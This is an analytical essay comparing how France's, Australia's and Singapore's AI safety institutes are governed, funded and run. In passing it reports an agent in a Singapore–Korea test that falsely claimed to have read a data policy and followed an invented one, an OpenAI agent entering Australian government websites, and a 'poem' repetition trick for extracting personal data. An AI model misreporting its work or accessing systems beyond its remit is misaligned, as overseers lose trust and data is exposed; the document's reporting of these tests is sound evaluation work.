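On 7 December 2026, about 22 months after its launch, INESIA held a conference on the evaluation and security of AI. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reports that the institute published its first work that day. It adds that France was trying to gain influence in AI safety because it was far behind the United States and China in building models. The institute had already contributed to an international exercise that tested models in several languages, for which France supplied data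 for the cybersecurity tests, according to Indiplomacy (2025).

The institute presented four lines of work, all of which ANSSI says are meant to adapt the State's response to the risks AI poses to national security.

The cybersecurity work measures how far a model could contribute to an attack on a computer system. In a technical report on this work, ANSSI, Inria and PEReN begin by observing that advanced models can analyse source code and carry out complex technical tasks, which could also help defenders find weaknesses quickly.

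Another line of work concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. ANSSI describes it in exactly the same words as the cybersecurity work, probably by mistake, but adds that the results inform official advice on deploying agents securely. That advice is useful to companies as well as ministries.

To assess chemical and biological risks, the institute measures how much sensitive knowledge a model reveals. This is a security task, and other institutes run similar tests.

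The work on information manipulation measures how models' outputs align with competing narratives in public debate. The results help officials detect and describe foreign influence campaigns, including those that use AI. The SGDSN already does this through Viginum, so the task's origin is fairly clear. It is also the most politically delicate of the four tasks, because the French government takes part in many of those debates and could be tempted to treat output that contradicts its position as a fault in the model.

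None of the four lines comes mainly from the economic side. Le Voyer had presented the AI Act as the framework for the whole institute, but ANSSI now describes it as something the security work also supports. The cybersecurity report does not list LNE, the member with the most experience of measuring reliability, among its named authors.

As a security agency, ANSSI would naturally stress the security results, and the DGE might describe the same conference differently. The members also do relevant work outside these four lines. On the day of the conference, three of them and the data protection authority, the CNIL, released PANAME, a free tool that checks whether an AI model has memorised personal data. People could once get ChatGPT to reveal such data by making it repeat the word "poem" (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). A privacy tool like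 PANAME helps companies follow the law and has little to do with foreign attackers.

Even so, the institute's public communication has shifted from the economy ministry towards the SGDSN. In January 2025 the ministry explained why France needed INESIA, and Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, launched it, talking about enabling people "to use AI in confidence", Indiplomacy reports. In December 2026 the SGDSN published the technical report and the conference press release on its website. Publication there is weak evidence of who makes the decisions, but together with the subjects of the four lines it suggests that the security side has had more influence on the first results.

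### What the institute plans for 2027

INESIA used the conference to set out five aims for 2027, and they are more evenly balanced than the results.

Better evaluation methods would serve both the secretariat and the directorate, since a badly designed test misleads military officers and buyers alike. The institute also wants "sovereign" skills in adversarial methods, so that French experts can red-team models without relying on foreigners. This aim comes primarily from the security side, though the government also treats technological sovereignty as an industrial goal. Following up the diagnosis of AI incidents resembles a cybersecurity agency's work after a break-in.

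The economic side has a clearer interest in closer ties with France's other AI evaluators, which could help the testing sector grow and make work like LNE's more central again. The last aim, more technical cooperation with the other AI safety institutes, is useful to both the security and economic sides. ANSSI gives no budget, deadline or number of tests for any of the five aims, so it will be hard to tell at the end of 2027 whether the institute has met them.

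### The audit court's verdict

The Cour des comptes has assessed INESIA only briefly. In November 2025 it recommended that the government put initiatives "such as INESIA" into practice, which implies that the institute still existed largely on paper. The court had done most of its investigation between March and May 2025, when the institute was a few months old. But the concern was fair, because INESIA didn't publish its first work until a year after the court's report.

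INESIA may simply have started slowly, like most of the French State's AI schemes, so its two parent bodies are not necessarily to blame for the delay. The State had planned to spend €1.1 billion on AI between 2023 and 2025, but because of these slow starts, only 35% had been paid out by the end of June 2025. The Canadian institute was also slow to publish, even though it had a single parent body and its own funding.

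The Cour des comptes did accept the argument for linking security to the economy, writing that progress on trust, evaluation and security also matters for the spread of AI and for industrial policy. It cited a survey in which 64% of French people had negative feelings about AI, compared with 54% in Germany and 50% in Italy. As in Canada, these figures don't show whether a testing institute would reduce the distrust. In the French survey, 59% of respondents feared for their jobs, a problem that safety tests cannot fix.

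### The case for and against two parents

The best argument for joint steering is that the DGE has to hear about attacks and weapons, and the SGDSN has to hear about companies that need usable rules. The economy ministry said in the announcement that support for innovation must "go hand in hand" with anticipating risks, Campus France reports. If Daviot's account of the cybersecurity strategy is right, that does not happen automatically when one ministry acts alone.

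Joint steering also lets the government use experts and testing facilities it already funds. A new agency would have had to recruit its own cybersecurity experts and build its own testing laboratory, competing with ANSSI and LNE for the same people. Le Voyer expected the four members to follow "a common strategy", and the two joint publications of December 2026 are some evidence that they can work together.

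The main argument against joint steering is that nobody is clearly in charge. ANSSI and LNE, in their accounts of INESIA, name two steering bodies but no director. Daviot described a similar weakness in an earlier arrangement. Cédric O, a junior minister for digital affairs, had broad responsibilities but no authority over any part of the administration, so he could not carry them out effectively on his own. INESIA also has missions but no administration. The Cour des comptes found the governance of French AI policy as a whole too complex and wanted a new central body, the SGIA, to direct that policy, though it also noted examples of successful coordination.

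The other objection is that the institute depends on what its members can spare. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reports that by August 2026 ANSSI was in such demand for assessments of AI systems that it sought an outside contractor to check its approach to future evaluations. With that much demand, ANSSI has to choose between INESIA's projects and everyone else's, and a serious cyberattack would take priority over INESIA's work.

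This second objection has less to do with joint steering than it appears. An institute without its own staff would depend on its members even under a single parent body, and two parent bodies could perhaps agree to fund a separate one. Parliament could solve the problem by giving INESIA a budget without changing who steers it.

The lack of a single head is harder to fix, because it follows from shared control. It has not led to any known dispute. The arrangement would be tested if the institute found that a leading French company's model gave useful help with a chemical weapon. The SGDSN would want the fault fixed and the details kept secret, while the DGE would also have to think about the company's customers and investors. ANSSI, Inria and LNE do not say in their accounts of the institute which of the two would make the final decision.

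## What can Australia's institute do as a branch of the industry department?

Australia's institute is a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR). Public servants staff it, and Tim Ayres, the Minister for Industry and Innovation, is responsible for it. It can study and test AI systems and advise the rest of government, but it cannot order a company to do anything. The government wants the institute's findings to reach businesses and the public mainly through the National AI Centre.

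Two ministerial submissions, which are briefings that officials send to ministers for a decision or for information, give the fullest account of the institute's design. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) released both under freedom of information law, with large parts blacked out. DISR officials finished the first, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), on 24 November 2025, a day before the government announced the institute. The second is a progress report from February 2026.

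### How the institute came about

Ayres, the Minister for Industry and Innovation, said in *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, "We signed up to an Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in 2024 in Seoul." That reads a lot into the statement from the Seoul summit, which did not oblige anyone to create an institute. His officials wrote more carefully that the announcement would "reaffirm" Australia's commitment to international work on AI safety, as a signatory of the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and the statement from the Paris summit.

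Domestic politics explains the timing at least as well. Ed Husic, the previous industry minister, had consulted for a year on mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, and said in January 2025 that the work was in its final stages. ACS, the professional body for Australian computing, reported that the government gave up on a dedicated AI law after the election. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that the institute replaced an advisory body, announced in 2024, that was expected to develop the guardrails. So the institute arrived just as the government was moving away from new rules and towards existing law. Officials called it "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach to AI".

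In the unredacted parts of the submissions, DISR officials give no reason for putting the institute in their own department. It was probably the default, as in Canada. Much of the early institute was existing work under a new name, since DISR already had a manager for AI safety, monitored risks and harms, and handled the international side of AI safety.

The plan for building the institute was to set up a project board in the first week, begin bringing in staff and computer systems in December, and have in-house testing of frontier AI running by 30 April 2026. Officials warned that hiring and procurement would take several months and slow down over the summer holidays. The government then released its overall AI strategy, the National AI Plan, on 2 December, with the institute as a central part of its pillar on keeping Australians safe.

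### Three objectives and four teams

The institute is part of DISR's Technology and Digital Policy Division, whose head, Simon Writer, cleared both submissions before they went to ministers. The establishment plan included recruiting one senior executive at Band 1, the lowest of the three senior executive ranks in the Australian Public Service and the usual rank for a branch head.

That executive is Kate Conroy, the general manager for AI governance. She is a philosopher and Air Force reservist who had led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI. The government did not announce her appointment publicly, which David Pocock, an independent senator, later questioned.

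In February 2026 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave the institute three objectives:

- help government understand new developments in AI and what they could lead to;
- help agencies and regulators respond to risks and harms in a coordinated way;
- shape how people develop, deploy and govern advanced AI, "in line with Australia's interests".

Only one of the four teams has testing as its main job. The Technical AI Safety Evaluation team tests advanced systems for new capabilities and ways they can fail. The Emerging AI Risks team monitors how companies are developing the technology and what harm it does once people use it. The AI Risk Advisory team advises agencies and regulators on good practice and works with outside experts and the intelligence community. The fourth team, AI Regulatory Engagement, receives and sorts requests from the rest of the public sector, follows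 changes in the law, and tracks whether the responsible agencies have acted on the risks they know about.

None of the three objectives mentions industry growth or productivity, although Ayres relied on both when he announced the institute. He said that AI, "adopted properly and safely", could revitalise industry and raise living standards. The remit would suit a central coordinating office, because most of it is about helping other parts of government do their jobs, and many of those answer to other ministers.

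The institute's rank matters because officials want it to "help ensure no risks or harms are overlooked". A branch head in the industry department therefore has to notice when, say, a health agency has not dealt with a problem, and then persuade that agency to act. She can report the gap to her minister, who can raise it with another minister, but she cannot instruct anyone outside her branch.

### Did the government promise a body that would enforce the law?

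The government seemed to offer more than this when it announced the institute. Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, said in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025) that the government would make sure it had the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law".

Many people took the sentence at face value. ACS reported that the institute would ensure compliance, and the trade site techpartner.news ran the headline *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*. Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions called the institute an important first step towards making AI models, including those from overseas, follow Australian laws and standards.

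The National AI Plan used softer wording a week later. In it, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* describes the institute as supporting existing regulators with "independent advice" for the same purpose, while agencies and regulators remain responsible for harms in their own fields. By February 2026, officials had ruled out the stronger reading. They told Charlton, whose name was on the original announcement, that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and "has no statutory powers".

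The government probably never planned an enforcement body, so this is unlikely to be a retreat. The submission of 24 November already described the institute's purpose as monitoring, testing and sharing information. A body that could demand documents or fine companies would have needed an act of parliament, and the readable parts of the establishment plan, which cover recruitment, computer systems and communications, don't mention a bill. Ayres and Charlton also said in the same announcement that the institute would support "best practice regulation" and work directly with regulators. Their sentence was most likely a loose way of saying that the institute would help the regulators who enforce the law. Officials had sent the minister's office a draft media release a few days earlier, at the office's request, but whether the draft included the sentence is not public.

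Whether or not the sentence is loosely worded, it could mislead people about where to go for help. Someone who believed it might take a complaint about a chatbot to the institute, which does not even offer a public advisory service. The complaint should go to the privacy, consumer protection or online safety regulator, depending on the harm.

The institute has no board or statute of its own to protect its "independent advice" from its department. Its independence depends on the public service convention that officials tell ministers what they think, and on ministers tolerating it. The institute may well still give regulators its honest technical opinion, and regulators may value an adviser that doesn't have to decide their cases.

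### The National AI Centre and the institute's public voice

The National AI Centre is also part of DISR, and its job is to help Australian organisations use AI. Officials made it the "primary channel" for passing the institute's findings to industry and the public. The institute gives the centre safety findings and advice on reducing risks, and the centre turns them into guidance for businesses to follow. Officials reasoned that the centre already has the contacts and communication platforms, so information should reach people efficiently and consistently.

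This is sensible for most findings. A small accountancy firm has little use for a technical report on how an AI agent behaves under attack, but it could use a page on what an agent should not have access to. The institute would have to spend part of a small budget building an audience that the centre already has.

The institute's *About us* page gives the centre the lead on "practical guidance for safe and responsible AI adoption". Such guidance tends to explain how to use a product carefully, which is a problem when the institute finds that people should not use the product at all. If the institute found that a popular AI agent leaked customers' data and no setting fixed it, it could tell the privacy regulator directly, but businesses would probably hear about it from the centre, whose purpose is to get them using AI. There is no known case of the centre softening a warning. Canada's innovation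 department has much the same conflict, but in Australia it affects how warnings reach the public as well as the minister's priorities.

The institute can still speak publicly under this arrangement, since its primary channel need not be its only one. Ayres and Charlton promised that it would publish research for industry, academics and the public, and Conroy has spoken about its plans at a public forum. The readable parts of the submissions don't show whether she could publish a damaging result about a named product if the department didn't want her to.

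The institute may also struggle to become well known. In a survey published by Minderoo (2026), a philanthropic foundation, only 9% of Australians had heard of the institute or the National AI Plan. The institute was very new at the time, so this is weak evidence about its performance. But the government expects it to "reinforce public confidence" in AI and in the institutions that govern it, and a body is unlikely to do much for public confidence if people have not heard of it and its findings reach them under another body's name.

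### What was running by late 2026

By mid-2026 the institute had a head, its own technical specialists and a public description of its work. It was working with the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and with CSIRO, the national science agency. It also had agreements with some frontier AI companies and sponsored the AI Safety Forum, an annual gathering of researchers.

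It is harder to tell whether in-house testing of frontier models began by 30 April. Australia's AI Safety Institute lists analysing and testing new models as its first goal, but the exercises it describes are joint exercises with the International Network. They cover testing methods, different languages and the risks of AI agents, such as data leaks and fraud. They drew on Australian researchers, and Australia could take part in exercises like these without a laboratory in DISR. In July 2026 Charlton called the institute "a national testing capability", but this description of its role does not establish that the equipment was running on time.

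The research is easier to trace. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) reports that Conroy's branch was working with Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, on what happens when AI agents deal with one another without supervision, and with CSIRO on alignment. The work with Gradient Institute led in August to the safety institute's first publication, a framework for managing the risks when one organisation's agents interact with those of its customers, suppliers or strangers (GovTech Review, *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents*, 2026). The French institute took more than twice as long to publish anything. However, DISR commissioned the Australian study from outside, so it is better evidence of what research the branch can buy than of what its own testers can do.

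An incident that began in June 2026 was a more demanding test of the coordinating role. An AI agent belonging to OpenAI got into government websites, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said this was unintentional, and first told Services Australia, the agency affected. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government ordered a rapid review in September, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran with several other bodies, including the institute.

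PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that nobody had considered the wider implications early on, because the government's procedures were built for malicious hackers and officials were unsure whether they were dealing with something new. The institute's second objective is meant to solve a problem close to this one. Yet the executive summary's call for better information sharing refers to "technical agencies, enabling agencies, and the National Cyber Security Coordinator" and does not name the institute, though it may count as one of the technical agencies. The institute was only months old, so it would be unfair to blame it for procedures it inherited. Still, when an AI incident became politically serious, the Prime Minister's department took the lead and the institute contributed.

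The Citizen's *Australia to create Office of AI* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI in July 2026 to coordinate the national response to the technology. The office will sit in the Prime Minister's department, according to Bai's *澳大利亚政府成立AI办公室* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Australia's public broadcaster. Ayres had said that the institute would be "in the heart of government", but an office under the Prime Minister fits that description better and will have an easier time getting other departments to cooperate. The institute would keep its technical work, but its job of making sure that agencies act on AI risks now overlaps with the office's.

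Enforcement may fall to another body. On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced a regulator with legal powers over frontier AI companies. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models (Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026)). The institute would be an obvious candidate to carry out some of those evaluations, but Xinhua's article does not mention the institute.

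### The budget and its critics

DISR's funding for the institute is A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. (Other accounts give slightly different four-year totals of A$29.4 million and A$29.9 million.) The average over the first four years is about A$7.5 million a year. Dudley-Nicholson reports that A$3.5 million was for the financial year in which a Senate hearing took place, a few weeks after Conroy's appointment. That was probably the first of the four years. If so, the other three average nearly A$8.8 million, and the permanent funding of A$7.9 million will be a modest cut.

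That money has one clear advantage over Canada's because it does not run out after a fixed number of years, but the complaint is that it is too small.

Good Ancestors, a policy charity, surveyed 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy in late 2025. More than half said they would not join an institute with less than A$10 million a year, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026). According to the blog Failure First, 77% of respondents recommended a budget of at least A$25 million a year, and over half suggested more than A$50 million. A$25 million is more than three times what the institute gets.

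These respondents stand to gain from a larger institute, which would mean more jobs and grants in their field. People also turn down fewer jobs than they say they will. Their answers are therefore a poor guide to the right budget, but the institute has to recruit from this group, so they are useful evidence that hiring may be difficult.

Ninety per cent of survey respondents said an overly bureaucratic culture would put them off, more than objected to the pay. Being a branch has its most direct effect on this bureaucracy. New staff join through the ordinary public service process and follow the same security and conflict-of-interest rules as other officials. The branch buys its computer systems under government-wide rules on procurement, spending and protective security. Some of these rules would apply to almost any public body, and an institute that may handle sensitive information needs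 strict rules. But a separate agency might have had more freedom over pay and hiring.

In the same survey, some 58% of respondents wanted the institute to cover both catastrophic risks and broader harms such as bias and loss of privacy, 31% wanted catastrophic risks only, and 11% wanted only the broader harms. At the AI Safety Forum in July 2026, Conroy set out plans to cover both frontier risks and harms already affecting Australians, with attention to the most vulnerable. Michael Noetel, a researcher at the University of Queensland, had argued for a narrower focus when the government announced the institute. He told ACS that other parts of government already dealt with current risks, so the institute needed a leader focused on frontier AI and credible in Silicon Valley. His colleague Alexander Saeri added that probing frontier systems takes computing power as well as talent, and a budget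 this small has to pay for both.

Writing after that forum, Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the institute "a critical step" and its remit significant, but doubted that its funding matched the speed of AI development and the range of problems. She compared the funding with about A$460 million for the British institute in the UK's 2025 spending review, about A$11 million a year for Singapore's and around A$50 million over five years for Canada's. The Canadian figure omits a further C$50 million that Canada's government had promised the month before, so the gap with Canada was wider than she suggested.

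These comparisons are rough, because Canada's institute passes much of its money to university researchers, while Australia's mostly pays for public servants who advise other public servants, which costs less. The comparison with Britain is more informative, because the British institute tests frontier models in depth and Australia's aims to do the same. No institute of this type, however well funded, could do everything Weatherall wants. For example, only parliament can create the legal duty of care she proposed for online services.

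*Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an article in the public policy journal Pearls and Irritations, argued for much more funding, up to A$100 million a year, and presented it as an investment in a growing industry. That argument should appeal particularly to an industry minister.

At the Senate hearing, Pocock contrasted the institute's budget with British and Canadian spending. Ayres defended it as a "substantial investment" and said the institute was one element of a three-part plan, was still hiring, and would grow stronger over time. He said it would stay in DISR and give advice rather than regulate, and that he had "no apprehensions" about the department's ability to give him frank advice on AI risks.

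He also said that Australia was following Britain and Canada, which had put their institutes in the relevant departments. Both did so at first, but the British institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, so only Canada still fits the comparison. The comparison also doesn't answer Pocock's point about money, because Britain has shown that an institute inside a department can have a budget many times larger than Australia's.

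### What the redactions hide

Australian officials mark each redaction in a released document with the section of the law they relied on. Many of the redactions in the two submissions are marked as internal deliberations. Others protect Cabinet discussions, national security or the department's own operations.

DISR removed the opening point of the argument from the November submission on Cabinet grounds, along with parts of the list of risks and dependencies. Officials may therefore have had a reason for choosing the industry department that the released text doesn't show. They may have compared a branch with a separate agency, or with one in the Prime Minister's department, in the removed passages.

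The security redactions are more surprising in papers about a new branch of an industry department. One comes straight after the paragraph on recruitment, and another covers the title of an attachment. National security was evidently part of the planning from the start. DISR also cited national security, along with internal deliberations, to redact almost everything in the February submission under the heading on progress towards making the institute operational. Officials would have used that section to tell Charlton whether they still expected to start testing by 30 April.

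## Is Singapore's institute run by a university or by the digital regulator?

Singapore's institute sits in a university, but the digital regulator seems to make most of the big decisions about it. In May 2024 the regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) as the institute. IMDA helps fund the centre, develops the policy that its research informs and represents the institute abroad, so it is understandable that people often wrongly place the institute inside IMDA.

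The official descriptions are not quite consistent. On the Singapore institute's website, the Digital Trust Centre is the "designated" institute and works "in partnership with" IMDA, but IMDA is also the "overall government agency" for the institute. The centre writes that it "houses" the institute. IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* (2026) names the centre and the institute side by side, as if they were separate, and describes the institute's job as developing policies as well as doing technical work.

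These accounts are consistent if the institute's name covers the joint work of a university centre and a team at IMDA. The institute's publications fit that reading. In 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute listed among its own resources a report that IMDA had produced with Terra Systems, a technology and cybersecurity company. The report covers a contest in which experts from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak data.

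### The centre's earlier life

In July 2021, IMDA and the National Research Foundation, which funds research for the government, promised to spend S$50 million on "digital trust" over five years, according to The Edge Markets' *Singapore to invest S$50 mil over next five years*. EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies* reports that IMDA later appointed NTU to establish a digital trust centre. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for IMDA, announced the centre's launch on 1 June 2022.

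"Trust technologies" are tools that let people rely on a digital system without taking its owner's word for it. Some let a hospital or a bank analyse sensitive data without revealing individual records. According to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), the centre would support research at universities and institutes, help companies turn the results into products, give businesses a place to experiment with sharing data, and train 100 research and development specialists.

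AI was a fairly small part of the centre's work. The centre divides its research into trusted analysis, accreditation, computing and identity, and it evaluates AI under accreditation, along with other digital products and services. A centre with this background would know a good deal about privacy and data security, but would have less reason to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

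The Digital Trust Centre and IMDA were already dividing their work in 2022 much as they do now. On the day of the launch, IMDA signed an agreement on privacy technologies with a centre of expertise in Montréal and named the Digital Trust Centre as the partner to carry it out.

### Did designation bring new money?

NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024), dated 22 May 2024, the week of the Seoul summit, credits the designation to IMDA. The designation gave an existing centre an extra job and a title that other governments would recognise, but no new money is known to have come with it.

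The institute's website still gives the centre's funding as the original S$50 million, which started on 1 October 2022. Someone has updated the site since the International Network changed its name in December 2025, so a large new grant would probably appear there.

The S$50 million grant is a poor measure of what Singapore spends on AI safety. Spread over five years, it roughly matches Weatherall's figure of about A$11 million a year for the Singapore institute. But that figure includes money for work on privacy, digital identity and secure computing, and leaves out whatever IMDA spends on its own staff and testing software, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is too high or too low.

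It is also unclear when the funding ends. If the five years began with the grant in October 2022, they run until the autumn of 2027. If they began with the promise in July 2021, they had ended by late 2026, although the centre could still be spending what was left.

Plenty of public research money could replace the original grant, which came from a national research plan that ran to 2025. In December 2025 the Singapore government announced the next plan, with S$37 billion for 2026 to 2030. In January 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development and Information promised more than S$1 billion for public AI research through 2030. Responsible AI is one of the priorities, according to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). The centre is an obvious candidate for some of this money, but no award to it is known.

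### A regulator that also develops the industry

IMDA is a statutory board, which in Singapore means an agency that parliament creates through a dedicated act and that works under a ministry but outside the civil service. IMDA works under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, which Teo heads. Legal Wires' *Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016* quotes the main provisions. IMDA is a legal person that can own property and go to court in its own name, so it is more independent than the departments that house the Canadian and Australian institutes, although the minister can give it directions.

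The act requires IMDA both to promote the growth and competitiveness of the information, communications and media industry and to regulate telecommunications and media services. Other countries often separate these jobs, because an agency responsible for an industry's growth may be reluctant to impose rules on it. Singapore combined them on purpose, and IMDA presents the combination as an advantage.

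IMDA opens its *Challenge Report* (2026) on the data-leak contest by saying that it wears "three concurrent hats": economic developer, regulator and "social leveler", meaning that it tries to make sure nobody is left behind. It counts research funding as part of its work as a developer, and trust in data and AI as part of its work as a regulator. IMDA therefore funds the Singapore institute in the first role and uses its results in the second.

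The functions that the act gives IMDA also explain its share of the institute's work better than its power to regulate does. The functions Legal Wires quotes include promoting research and development, advising the government, representing Singapore internationally and promoting self-regulation "where suitable". Funding the centre, developing policy, negotiating with other institutes and publishing voluntary tools each fit one of these functions. None of this work requires IMDA to give an order to an AI company.

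### Who decides what

IMDA chose the host in 2022 and the institute in 2024, and it funds the institute jointly with the National Research Foundation. According to the institute's website, IMDA is also responsible for "baseline policy" and for relations with other institutes and government agencies.

Agreements with governments and companies follow the same pattern. Teo signed the cooperation agreement with the United Kingdom in November 2024. It covers work between IMDA and the British technology department as well as between the two institutes (Thian, *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*). The ministry, not the university, signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2026 on evaluating the company's models (Koh 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Singapore had made a testing agreement with Microsoft that June.

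NTU hosts the centre and handles enquiries about both the centre and the institute. Professor Lam Kwok Yan is the centre's executive director. The centre also brings in researchers from other institutions, so NTU's role is partly to organise work nationally. IMDA, the digital regulator, is also a partner in the technical work, so policy and science are not neatly divided between the regulator and the university.

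Several important decisions can't be assigned to either side from what the two have published:

- who chooses the topics of the institute's tests, and whether IMDA can refuse one;
- who approves a result before publication;
- how much of the S$50 million goes to AI safety;
- who employs the people who carry out the tests.

A university researcher can usually publish without asking a ministry, but an official at a statutory board has to consider the views of a chief executive and a minister. The institute's main technical report of 2026 identifies its Singapore authors only by the institute's name, so a reader can't tell whether they are university researchers or statutory board officials.

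IMDA could presumably withdraw the designation as easily as it gave it. Singapore would then have no institute, though the university would still have its research centre. This gives IMDA considerable power even if it never withdraws the designation.

### The four initial research areas

IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists four areas for the institute. The first, testing and evaluation, involves developing better ways to test AI models. NTU's page on the institute describes plans for automated red-teaming and for using one language model to attack another, since a model can produce far more varied attacks than a person writing them by hand.

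Research on safe model design, development and deployment aims to prevent harm before it shows up in tests. Researchers look for ways to filter harmful output or to make a trained model forget particular material, known as machine unlearning. In one project at NTU, researchers are trying to reduce hallucinations, false statements that models present as fact.

Content assurance deals with AI-generated material. The centre wants to tell it apart from human work, partly by using watermarks, which are hidden signals in a text, image or recording. It also wants to trace harmful material to the person who made it, which could help the authorities hold someone responsible.

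The centre's governance and policy work ties it most closely to the regulator. IMDA expects "science-based input to our work in AI governance", which means that the institute supplies evidence and IMDA writes the frameworks.

The areas are very broad, and the first projects suggest that the centre partly filled them with research it already had. NTU lists six projects (three of its own, two at the government research agency A*STAR and one at the National University of Singapore) and states how each is relevant to the institute. Some of the connections are loose. For example, NTU lists a project on verifiable computation, which lets someone check that an untrusted computer has done a calculation correctly, under improving language models.

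By 2026 the institute was presenting its work under a different set of three headings. The first is technical testing, with an emphasis on languages other than English and on AI agents. The second, which is newer, covers effects on society, such as emotional dependence on chatbots and "cognitive offloading" (leaving one's thinking to a machine). The third is international partnerships. Content assurance no longer has its own heading, though the research may well continue at the university.

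Neither version has a heading for weapons or loss of human control, both of which the British government put near the top of its list in 2023. The testing work could include them, but the institute's published tests mostly concern failures that an ordinary company or user might run into.

### How research reaches IMDA's voluntary tools

AI Verify, the best known of these tools, is a testing framework with software that a company can run on its own AI system. The company can check, for example, whether the system is fair and robust, and show customers the results. IMDA developed AI Verify with the Personal Data Protection Commission, the privacy regulator. Ten companies helped test an early version.

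IMDA has since called AI Verify a key outcome of the cooperation between government, researchers and industry that the centre supports. IMDA launched the first version at Davos shortly before the centre opened, so that version can't have come from the centre's research. The centre may have contributed to later versions, and its work on fairness testing overlaps with AI Verify.

A technology group inside IMDA built Project Moonshot, a newer toolkit that tests large language models with benchmarks and automated red-teaming. Anyone can use it for free. In a trial with a Singapore university and Amazon Web Services, Moonshot showed that an AI mathematics tutor would stray outside its subject and answer questions about science.

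A joint test with South Korea's institute is the best example among the institute's own projects of research that could improve such tools. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes the design. The two institutes gave AI agents ordinary office jobs, such as preparing for a new employee or handling a refund. They tested whether an agent would leak private information while doing what a well-meaning user had asked, with nobody attacking it.

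Each agent worked with mock email, calendars, files and databases, while a second model simulated the user. For every task, the testers wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some on whether the agent did the job and others on whether it protected the data. Another model judged the results, and people checked a tenth of them. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran 11 scenarios ten times on each of three models.

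The best model did the whole job correctly and safely in 39% of Singapore's runs but only 8% of South Korea's. The three models ranked in the same order in both countries, but the gap shows that a single score means little without a description of the test. The human checkers disagreed with the judging model on 18% of safety decisions.

Some of the failures would be hard to spot from an agent's final answer. One agent couldn't open the file with the company's rules for sharing data. It reported that it had read the file, but it had made up a policy and followed that instead.

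The weakest model met 64% of the safety criteria that the Singapore testers could judge. They could not judge 26% of all the criteria because the agent had not got far enough in the task to face the risk, as when an agent fails to send an email that might have leaked data. In South Korea's runs that share was 82%. The institutes therefore reported competence and safety separately, along with the share of criteria that testers could not judge.

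*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller results, from 12 tasks. The testers started with three types of leak and added two after studying what the agents did: collecting more data than the task needed, and going into unrelated records or systems. Lam has argued for building up a classification of AI risks in this way before anyone tries to write a single safety framework.

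A company that tests its own agent can use these lessons. For example, it should ask whether an email contained a password rather than whether it contained anything sensitive, because two judges are more likely to agree on the first question. The institute also published its tasks and testing software, so others can reuse them.

It is harder to show that the lessons have reached IMDA's guidance. IMDA's voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) came out in the same month as the first Korean results. IMDA credits tests by more than 30 companies and a consultation that drew comments from over 60. The May 2025 draft already covered data disclosure, according to MLex's *Singapore publishes testing report, starter kit for generative AI apps* (2025), so the topic did not come from the published Korean test.

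The institute's use of IMDA's tools in its research is easier to document. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that Singapore ran its part of the International Network's joint test of AI agents on Moonshot, which the regulator's engineers had built. Using the software for research should reveal faults that IMDA can then fix. This is a more believable way for research to shape the tools than officials turning professors' discoveries into checklists.

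### What the university adds, and where it falls short

The clearest benefit of using a university centre is access to researchers. The centre can support work at several institutions without turning the scientists into officials, which matters because bureaucracy can deter specialists, as the Good Ancestors survey found in Australia. In Singapore, researchers can stay in their laboratories and still contribute to the national institute. Mohan Kankanhalli, who directs an AI institute at the National University of Singapore, told IMDA that the agency gives researchers access to real problems and ensures long-term funding. His field benefits from that funding, but the arrangement he describes is sensible.

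A company might also discuss a weakness in its product more openly with university academics than with an agency that supervises parts of its business. But IMDA is a partner in the institute's technical work, so a careful company would assume that IMDA will hear about the weakness.

Some businesses prefer to have the regulator's name attached to a safety evaluation. Lee Gang, whose company ELGO AI builds AI systems and has taken part in a Moonshot project, said that clients ask why they should believe an evaluation, and that "AI Verify and IMDA give that credibility". IMDA published the remark, so it isn't neutral evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that distance from the regulator always makes an institute more trusted.

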